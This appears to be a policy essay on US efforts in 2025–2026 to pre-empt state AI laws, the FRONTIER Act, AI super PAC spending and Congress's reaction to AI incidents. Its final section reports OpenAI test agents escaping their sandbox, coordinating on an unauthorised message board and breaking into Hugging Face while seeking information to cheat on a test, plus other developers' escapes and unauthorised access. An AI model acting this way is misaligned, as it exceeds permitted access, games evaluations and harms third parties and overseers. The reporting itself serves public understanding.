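The House Energy and Commerce Committee added a provision to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It exempted laws that removed obstacles to AI and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. It set no federal safety rules to replace the state rules it would suspend. The provision filled about two pages of a roughly thousand-page bill, which carried most of President Trump's domestic programme and passed the House on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214.

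Twelve days later Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, wrote on X that she had not known about the provision and would have voted against the bill if she had. The bill had passed by one vote, so hers could have defeated it. But party leaders would probably have found another vote or dropped the provision, since few Republicans wanted to lose a tax bill over AI.

In mid-May, Democrats on the committee attacked the two-page provision overriding state AI laws. Six days before the House vote, 40 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it. In June, 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors sent separate letters opposing it. The governors were led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. Child-safety campaigners also objected, as did people in Tennessee's music business, who wanted to keep a state law against AI imitations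 of singers.

Olson's argument explains this resistance better than public opinion does. The moratorium would have taken power from state attorneys general, governors and legislators, a small group who knew exactly what they stood to lose and already had staff and press officers to make their case. The public's diffuse interest in AI rules happened to coincide with these officials' concentrated interest in keeping the authority to write them.

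The sponsors had chosen a budget bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but each provision in it must affect federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. On 29 June he agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for artists. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, in moving to delete the provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to delete it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

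That margin exaggerates the opposition. Even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost, and senators who would have accepted the compromise two days earlier could safely join the winning side. Still, the episode fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics, because the provision did well as one of hundreds in a budget bill until people debated it separately. The attention, though, came mostly from officials and organised groups. A year later, hardly anyone named technology in answer to Gallup's open question.

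### Pre-emption by order

House leaders next tried to put the override in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that this also failed. With no statute expected, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025.

An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. This one relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains. It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving "non-deployment" money from the BEAD programme, a $42.5 billion federal fund for extending broadband. Non-deployment money goes to purposes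 other than building networks.

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws. This is hard to dispute as constitutional law, but a state may still soften a law to avoid a lawsuit or keep a grant. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder one while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original and before any court had ruled. The suits were probably not the only cause, since Colorado's legislators had already postponed the act under pressure from businesses.

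The White House also lobbied state legislators directly. In February 2026 it wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill, which it considered "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. There is no evidence that AI decided the race, but defying the White House on the issue evidently didn't stop him from winning.

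On 20 March 2026, the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Electronic Privacy Information Center called it "light on protection", while Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, welcomed its urgency. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a draft policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Neither document was a statute, so the state frontier laws remained in force.

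### The draft of 4 June

The executive branch's limited power helps explain why the next proposal offered so much more than the moratorium had. An industry that wants to prevent regulation usually benefits when Congress does nothing, but one that wants to remove state laws needs Congress to act. That takes 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats, who could therefore ask for federal safety rules in exchange.

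On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people and companies use AI. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the audit and transparency duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

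Trahan's office said the bill would override California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, on watermarking. It said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* read the draft as leaving state frontier laws alone, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and pre-empting it. State attorneys general would have enforced the federal standards instead of their states' own.

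Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The union federation AFL-CIO opposed it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, ran advertisements in Trahan's state. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft could not serve "as the basis for productive dialogue". On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the three-year freeze in court to challenge state laws well beyond its intended scope.

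In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI took the less common position that the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed but would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so much state law.

### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills, partly because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees. The frontier rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Accounts differ on when the sponsors introduced it, but the official history in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) gives 23 July 2026. The House referred the bill to two committees that day, and the history lists no later action.

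The bill covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. It sorts them into tiers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out each tier's duties, which include those of the tiers below it.

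| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | No minimum | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents |
| **Large** | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo an annual audit, register, and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
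| **Very large** | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Keep an independent verification organisation for continuous assessment |

The spending test would cover companies that the state laws mostly miss. A start-up that had spent $2 billion on its models and sold only $60 million worth of services would count as large under this test, but its revenue would be far below California's $500 million threshold.

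Incident reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could ask for copies. Reportable incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The summary mentions no injury requirement for loss of control, whereas SB 53's equivalent clause applies only if someone dies or is hurt.

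The annual audit would check whether a large developer complies with its own framework, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would face a harder test, in which a verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary would judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The summary defines the level as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organisation would have access to unredacted records at any time.

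That standard could be lenient. The hypothetical model described earlier has an expected toll of one death, and almost any widely used model could be credited with larger benefits. An assessor who gave extra weight to disasters would reach a different answer, so the result depends heavily on how the Under Secretary's rules require assessors to weigh harms against benefits.

The emergency orders have no counterpart in the state laws. An assessor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would lapse after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand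 a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington.

This is close to the power to ground an aircraft, although developers would still not need government approval before releasing a model. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which would protect developers from improvised action by a future president.

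A developer that breaks an emergency order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. Other violations carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

### The pre-emption clause and its rewrite

Section 9(b) of the bill, as introduced, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. This is much narrower than the June draft. The bill would preserve general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors and rules on what states buy. Bonta's suit against OpenAI, for example, rests on general laws that the bill would leave in place.

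Within those three areas, the clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The June draft had an expiry date, but the summary mentions none, so a narrower override could last much longer.

Safety groups mostly welcomed the change. *What They're Saying*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes Bullock calling the revised version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift". The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for frameworks and the licensing rules for assessors, so if state duties ended at once, some might have no working substitute for half a year.

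On 19 November, after the election, Trahan released a summary of a new version with floor pre-emption, under which federal law would displace weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place. She has not published the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not endorsed the changes. According to Politico, the new version would also widen the rules on reporting incidents. It would make developers disclose recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to create more advanced AI with little human involvement, and submit to audits of it.

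A federal floor would still leave courts or officials to decide what "stricter" means. A 72-hour reporting deadline is stricter than a 15-day one. It is harder to compare a law that requires a yearly audit against the company's own plan with one that requires an audit every two years against standards set by the state. A developer could plausibly argue that either law protects the public better.

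### One national rule or many

Supporters of a single rule have a strong argument that the federal government should set it. A model released in California is available in Texas the same day, and a catastrophe would not stop at a state border. When California sets a duty for every major developer, it makes policy for people who did not elect its legislators. The federal government also has the intelligence agencies and the authority over interstate commerce that an emergency order would require. Fiefia, who opposes broad pre-emption, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

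Businesses emphasise the cost of complying with different rules. Schruers cites online safety laws that make companies verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do it. He argues that small firms suffer most. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the draft, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause the country to fall behind China.

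These complaints have less force against frontier laws than against state AI laws in general. Only three states have frontier laws, and all three laws use the same thresholds and exempt small firms from the heaviest duties. A developer that meets the strictest deadline and hires an auditor can probably comply with all three. Broadband Breakfast cites a CCIA estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers every kind of state AI law, so it doesn't measure the cost of SB 53.

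The best argument for state authority is that states can correct mistakes more easily than Congress can. A state legislature can change a bad rule within a year, and other states can avoid it in the meantime. Replacing a bad federal rule that forbids alternatives would take another bill through both chambers, with the same 60-vote threshold that makes the first one so difficult to pass. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told a panel in December, according to Keith. The FRONTIER Act partly meets this objection by letting the Under Secretary write rules, but the summary describes that power as narrow, and the coverage thresholds can only go up.

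Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that state lawmakers have been the backstop on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. Butler, on the same panel as Fiefia, proposed that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them nationally, which would give companies a common standard without weakening any state's protections.

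The case for overriding state laws therefore depends largely on what Congress offers in exchange. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them. The July bill would remove a few state duties similar to its own and add larger fines and the power to stop a model. Someone worried mainly about catastrophe could reasonably accept that trade if the federal duties start before the state ones end. A federal floor, which states could exceed, is safer still for the public, but it gives companies less of the uniformity they want and so less reason to support the bill.

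### How much Congress cared

Congressional staff expected little of this to become law. In the April 2026 Punchbowl News survey, in which 6% of senior staff put AI or data centres among voters' top three issues, just 11% said a federal AI framework was likely to pass before the end of the current Congress (18% of Republican staff and 5% of Democratic staff). By comparison, 48% named the farm bill, 43% protections for children online and 37% rules on crypto markets. The survey predates the detailed bill drafted in June and the alarming breach in July, so the results don't reflect either.

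The bills' progress through the House has largely justified the pessimism. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte says that 11 bills from the package had cleared the House Science Committee by September, but none had reached the floor. He hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who supports the effort, said he had not yet seen a serious AI bill come to the floor. Frontier safety received almost no legislative attention in this Congress as measured by floor votes and enacted laws, the measures that are hardest to inflate.

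### The money

Crypto legislation is not a popular cause either, but staff thought it was more than three times as likely to pass. Part of the reason may be Fairshake, a super PAC funded by crypto companies. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Fairshake spent $200 million on the 2024 elections and that a major bill on stablecoins later became law. Two networks of AI groups tried the same approach in 2026.

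Leading the Future wants a national framework and light regulation. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity. Public First wants stricter rules and has fought attempts to override state laws. Its donors include Anthropic, which gave $20 million to an affiliated non-profit, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. The non-profit does not publish a list of donors. A spokesman told CNBC that Anthropic's gift could be used only to educate the public about AI policy.

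The two groups disagree less than their advertisements imply. Leading the Future supports New York's RAISE Act in its final form, and Carson, who also runs Public First, told CNBC that pre-empting state laws would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law.

Published spending totals vary, mainly because they cover different periods. Shortly before New York's primary on 23 June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* used figures from OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign money. CNBC counted spending through the end of June. NDTV Profit published totals compiled after the election.

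| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Spent by mid-June** (OpenSecrets, congressional races) | $23.5 million | $16.6 million |
| **Spent by end of June** (CNBC) | Over $24 million | $20 million |
| **Spent by the election** (NDTV Profit) | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| **Raised** | Over $75 million (Michigan Public) or $125 million (CNBC) | $80 million by end of June (CNBC) |

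CNBC's figure for Leading the Future's fundraising is the larger one even though it runs only to the end of 2025, so dates cannot explain the gap. The group supplied that figure and may have counted pledges or money held by affiliates. It also announced $140 million in commitments, more than twice its reported spending. The amounts committed, raised and spent are different quantities, and the largest number usually appears in the group's own announcements.

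Affiliates also make spending on single races hard to pin down. NDTV Profit reports that the Leading the Future network spent over $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) gives the figure as $4.8 million and attributes the money to a closely linked super PAC.

### The Bores primary

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, who ran in a Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, largely because he had pushed for a tougher version of the act than the one that became law, according to CNBC. Michigan Public put both sides' combined spending at over $15 million before the vote. NDTV Profit reported after the election that Public First alone had spent $15 million, which would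 bring the total to about $23 million.

Bores lost even though his supporters outspent the industry's network nearly two to one, according to the later figures. That makes it hard to conclude that Leading the Future's spending caused his defeat, although NDTV Profit calls it perhaps the group's highest-profile achievement. Michigan Public noted before the vote that the advertising seemed mainly to have made him better known.

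The message to other politicians may have mattered more than the seat. Molly White, a researcher who follows the industry, predicted that whichever side won would use the result to threaten other candidates. If the threat worked, the effect would be hard to observe, because it would consist of bills that nobody introduced. The victory also hurt the group's funding. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again.

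### What the win rates show

Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races for Congress, or 85%, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published the count. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17, or 59%. These rates mostly reflect which races the groups chose. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance should expect about 41 wins, 38 from the first set and three from the second, even if its money changes nothing.

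Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, some of them with little record on AI. Miller and colleagues add that both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in the general election, so most of the November wins owe more to party and district than to either group. Money was more likely to matter in close primaries. Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, narrowly won hers in North Carolina with more than $1.6 million in support from a Public First PAC. Judging whether that support made a difference would require knowing how she would have done without it.

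Donors who want to influence policy also need the candidates they help elect to agree with them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 of support, stressed innovation and competitiveness, which is closer to what the group wanted.

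Lobbying may influence legislation more than election spending does, because it continues while members and staff are writing bills. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million lobbying Congress on all issues, including AI, in 2025, according to figures from the campaign-finance group Issue One reported by Michigan Public. That is nearly as much as Leading the Future reported spending on the whole election.

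### After the election

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the new House, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of 100 in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act will expire in early January, but Trahan can reintroduce it in a House her party controls. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with Public First's support.

A bill backed by every Democratic senator would still need four Republican votes to end debate. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, made the same point after the election, saying that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The 99–1 vote is a poor guide to which Republicans might supply those votes, because a Republican can defend a state's right to make its own rules and still oppose federal audits. Steve Scalise, the outgoing House majority leader, told CNBC in July that overriding state laws was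 "going to be the foundation of anything we do". A federal floor would not meet that demand, because states could still set stricter rules.

Trump could also veto the bill. Overriding him would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. If every Democrat agreed, that would require 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. His administration fought a Utah bill with milder versions of the same duties. But Bullock describes a marked change in the administration's attitude after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, in April 2026. In early June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. He might accept mandatory rules if they came with strong pre-emption, but Trahan has just weakened the bill's pre-emption.

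Democrats have not settled which committee should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI. Such a committee could hold hearings on all the subjects that the June draft divided among eight committees, though select committees usually can't send bills to the floor themselves. According to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland backed a joint committee of both chambers when he ran for Senate Democratic leader. He lost to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer has not said where he stands.

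## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the response in Congress

In July 2026, while Congress was still arguing over state laws, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code and AI models. An agent is a program that breaks a goal into steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser. OpenAI had meant to confine the agents to an isolated test environment, and nobody told them to attack anyone. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), OpenAI said the agents were looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the test.

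Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to Fortune, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 26 August the non-profit research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent review, which MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* summarises. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

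Anthropic later disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, and Meta disclosed an escape from a test environment. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) says that agents targeted an Australian government website containing health information, and mentions reports of attempted hacks of two US federal agencies.

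The same law firm describes an earlier case that got far less political attention. In May, an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a public software registry, to pause new sign-ups. Independent researchers only later tied the attack to OpenAI agents, and OpenAI has said it is investigating. People could see the damage in May but didn't know its cause, so nobody had reason to call for AI legislation. In the July breach, the victim was known and the culprit was identified within days.

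### Focusing events

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared how Congress reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at nearly the same time. The timing matters because groups that benefit from existing policy usually try to keep a problem off the agenda, and a sudden event gives them no chance to prepare.

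Birkland also found that an event has little effect unless an organised group explains it to legislators as a failure of policy and tells them what to do about it. Scientists and engineers did this after earthquakes, so Congress discussed how to prevent damage as well as how to pay for it. No comparable group did so after hurricanes, which led mostly to relief money. After the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, well-organised groups on both sides disputed what the accident meant.

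The Exxon Valdez oil spill is the standard case of a focusing event that led to legislation. Bills on liability for oil spills had been stuck in Congress for more than a decade when the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Television showed dying seabirds for weeks, environmental groups had their demands ready, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990.

The Hugging Face breach meets some of these conditions better than others. It was sudden and, as far as anyone knew in July, almost without precedent. Organised groups, including the safety campaigners and the Public First network, were ready to use it, and a detailed federal bill had been in circulation since June. The other side was organised too, as it was over nuclear power. The breach falls short on visible harm. It hit the servers of a technology company most Americans had never heard of, injured no one and left nothing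 to film. It still counts under Birkland's definition because it revealed the possibility of worse, but only people who already understood that possibility were likely to be alarmed. His theory would therefore predict a stronger reaction among officials and specialists than among voters.

### No clear shift in the polls

Gallup's monthly question about the country's most important problem allows the best available comparison of public concern before and after Hugging Face announced the breach, because the wording never changes. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults for the July poll between the 1st and the 19th, so most of the interviews took place before the announcement, and all of them before OpenAI had traced the attack to its agents. Fewer than 0.5% named the advancement of computers or technology in July, compared with 1% in both August and September.

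That apparent increase is within the noise. April's figure, from well before the breach, was also 1%. Because Gallup rounds to whole numbers, 1% in a sample of 1,000 could mean anywhere from 5 to 14 people, and the sampling error is about as large as the apparent change. The true share may have doubled or even tripled, but it would still have been tiny.

Over the same three months, mentions of war in the Middle East in Gallup's polling rose from 3% to 5% and then 7%, and mentions of fuel prices rose from 2% to 4%. If the breach had alarmed the public as much as these subjects did, it should have appeared in the series by September. The September poll may have been taken too early to reflect events later that month, when AI safety was in the news far more than in July.

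For awareness and worry, the evidence is thinner. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys with the same wording, one from February and March and the other from 16 June to 19 July. They make a good baseline, since 1,241 people answered both, but the second ended three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Opinion of AI in general was steady between them:

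| | February–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard at least a moderate amount about AI | 78% | 76% |
| Expected AI's impact on the US to be negative | 42% | 39% |
| Said government had done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |
| Opposed new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% |

Only the change in opinion on data centres, which occurred in the months before the breach, is statistically significant. It shows that the survey can detect a real shift in opinion. A third wave with the same panel would show whether the breach changed opinion, provided the effect was larger than about five points.

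The panel also provides evidence on Converse's doubts about survey answers and whether they reflect real opinions. People's answers about AI's likely impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64 between the two waves, where 1 would mean perfect consistency and random answers would give about zero. Answers are more likely to stay stable over four quiet months than over a year of argument, but the correlation is still higher than one would expect if most respondents were making up their answers on the spot.

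*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. The annual comparison doesn't show how much of that rise happened in July, and a security breach is not an obvious reason to fear for one's job. The October poll in which 73% of adults saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems seems more relevant, but there is no earlier result for comparison.

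None of these polls shows a clear shift after July. This is fairly good evidence that the breach had little effect on salience among the general public, but the absence of a clear shift in worry mostly reflects a lack of suitable polls.

Some legislators had a different impression. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said AI was "consistently one of the top issues" when he talked to voters at home (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). People who seek out their representative are not a random sample, and Foster, a physicist, has an unusual interest in the subject. But a concerned minority can influence members of Congress, as it does on guns.

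### Congress reacts in September

Congress did react, about two months later.

| 2026 | In Congress | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 23 July | Sponsors introduce the FRONTIER Act, drafted in June | |
| 30 July | | Anthropic discloses its own incidents |
| 18 August | | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 26 August | | METR and Redwood publish their review |
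| 5–11 September | Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI; three senators discuss a safety bill | An Anthropic researcher resigns in protest; OpenAI asks for mandatory federal rules |
| 15 September | Ten House members ask their leaders for legislation | |
| 29 September | | Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
| 30 September | Hawley's subcommittee holds a hearing | A Federal Trade Commission official confirms an inquiry into AI developers |
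| 1 October | Hawley and Chris Murphy announce a liability bill | |
| 7 October | Maria Cantwell publishes a framework on catastrophic risk | |
| 19 November | House members launch an AI safety caucus | |

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions about the attack and the company's handling of it, with answers due by 1 October. In his letter, he called OpenAI's test "reckless". Hawley later said that Altman had declined to appear before the Senate, according to RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026).

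Hawley held the 30 September hearing in the subcommittee he chairs, which covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that agents could now complete tasks that would take human experts days, and that they worked too fast for people to supervise in detail. He asked for more public information about incidents, and several senators agreed. Others were more concerned about China. Krishnan (2026) notes in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended with no agreement on next steps. Chairs can schedule hearings on subjects that interest them, so this one is stronger evidence of Hawley's priorities than of the Senate's.

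By then, Congress was also responding to events other than the breach. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. Within days, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, were discussing a bipartisan safety bill, which they hoped to introduce within a week. LaCasse cites a Semafor report in which people familiar with the talks said that Coxon's resignation was the main motive. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), dated 18 November, includes no bill from the three senators in its discussion of frontier safety and cybersecurity.

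If Semafor's sources were right, a warning from one named man, Coxon, got the Senate majority leader to engage with the issue after an attack on a company by 700 agents had failed to do so. This seems to fit the practical version of the missing-victims explanation, in which a person matters because he can speak, testify and give interviews. But the effects of the two events are hard to separate, because Coxon's warning would probably have had less influence if OpenAI's agents had stayed inside their test environment that summer.

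On 15 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. They called the incidents "warning shots" and pointed out that OpenAI had been unaware of the attack for about a week. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that Johnson then cancelled that Thursday's votes and that the House left a day early for a recess that ran until after the election.

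Two days before the letter, Johnson told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI than the people developing it, as Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* reports. President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" the next day and argued that the government already had enough authority over AI companies.

### What legislators drafted before and after the breach

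Several of the proposals members promoted in September predated the breach. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, was already pending in April. It would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before releasing them. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes the bill as allowing the department to nationalise a model it judged too dangerous. The FRONTIER Act's provisions for incident reports and emergency orders also date from before July.

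The ten House members' letter also relied on existing bills. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* lists some of the bills the group wanted to speed up. One would have the Federal Trade Commission set rules for public reporting on training data, and another concerns AI's environmental impact. Neither would have done much to keep agents inside a test environment. Kingdon's account would predict this use of ready-made proposals.

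The proposals that emerged after July match the event more closely.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** | Sen. Bernie Sanders (independent), Rep. Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban the release of superintelligent AI, and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public | Introduced in both chambers in September |
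| **AI Agent Accountability Act** | Sens. Josh Hawley (Republican), Chris Murphy (Democrat) | Extend the main federal anti-hacking law to people who recklessly run agents that hack, and to developers who fail to take reasonable safeguards | Announced 1 October |
| **CLAIM Act** | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Let people sue the operators and developers of agents over hacking | Proposed by mid-November |
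| **Stop Rogue AI Act** | Rep. Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) | Tell the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write security standards for organisations that use agents | Proposed by mid-November |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Rep. Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Require a technical means of shutting a system down, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | Lieu plans to push it in the next Congress |

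Congress had passed none of these proposals by 4 December. Some of the dates are approximate. Grande (2026) reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that a House Democrat released a draft bill on 7 October to make it easier to sue AI developers, which may have been the CLAIM Act. The kill switch had already appeared in California's SB 1047 in 2024, and Lieu was calling for it again by the second week of September.

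The Hawley–Murphy bill has the widest political range, because its sponsors, a conservative Republican and a progressive Democrat, share a principle that both can explain in one sentence. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley's version as "if you break it, you pay for it". He said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and his argument doesn't depend on the answer. The bill also carries criminal penalties, and Murphy spoke of prison for the heads of AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

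The newest institution is the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) cites the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as reasons for founding it. The caucus intends to convene developers, experts and officials to brief members soon after any serious incident, and to endorse bipartisan bills. It is an informal group that cannot issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor.

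Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counts seven Republicans among the 26 founding members and finds that notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. Including the three co-chairs, one of whom is a Republican, the total is eight Republicans out of 29. Three of the eight represent Utah, where the White House had lobbied against Doug Fiefia's bill in February. Joining a caucus commits a member to very little, but these eight publicly associated themselves with a cause that their party's president had dismissed two months earlier.

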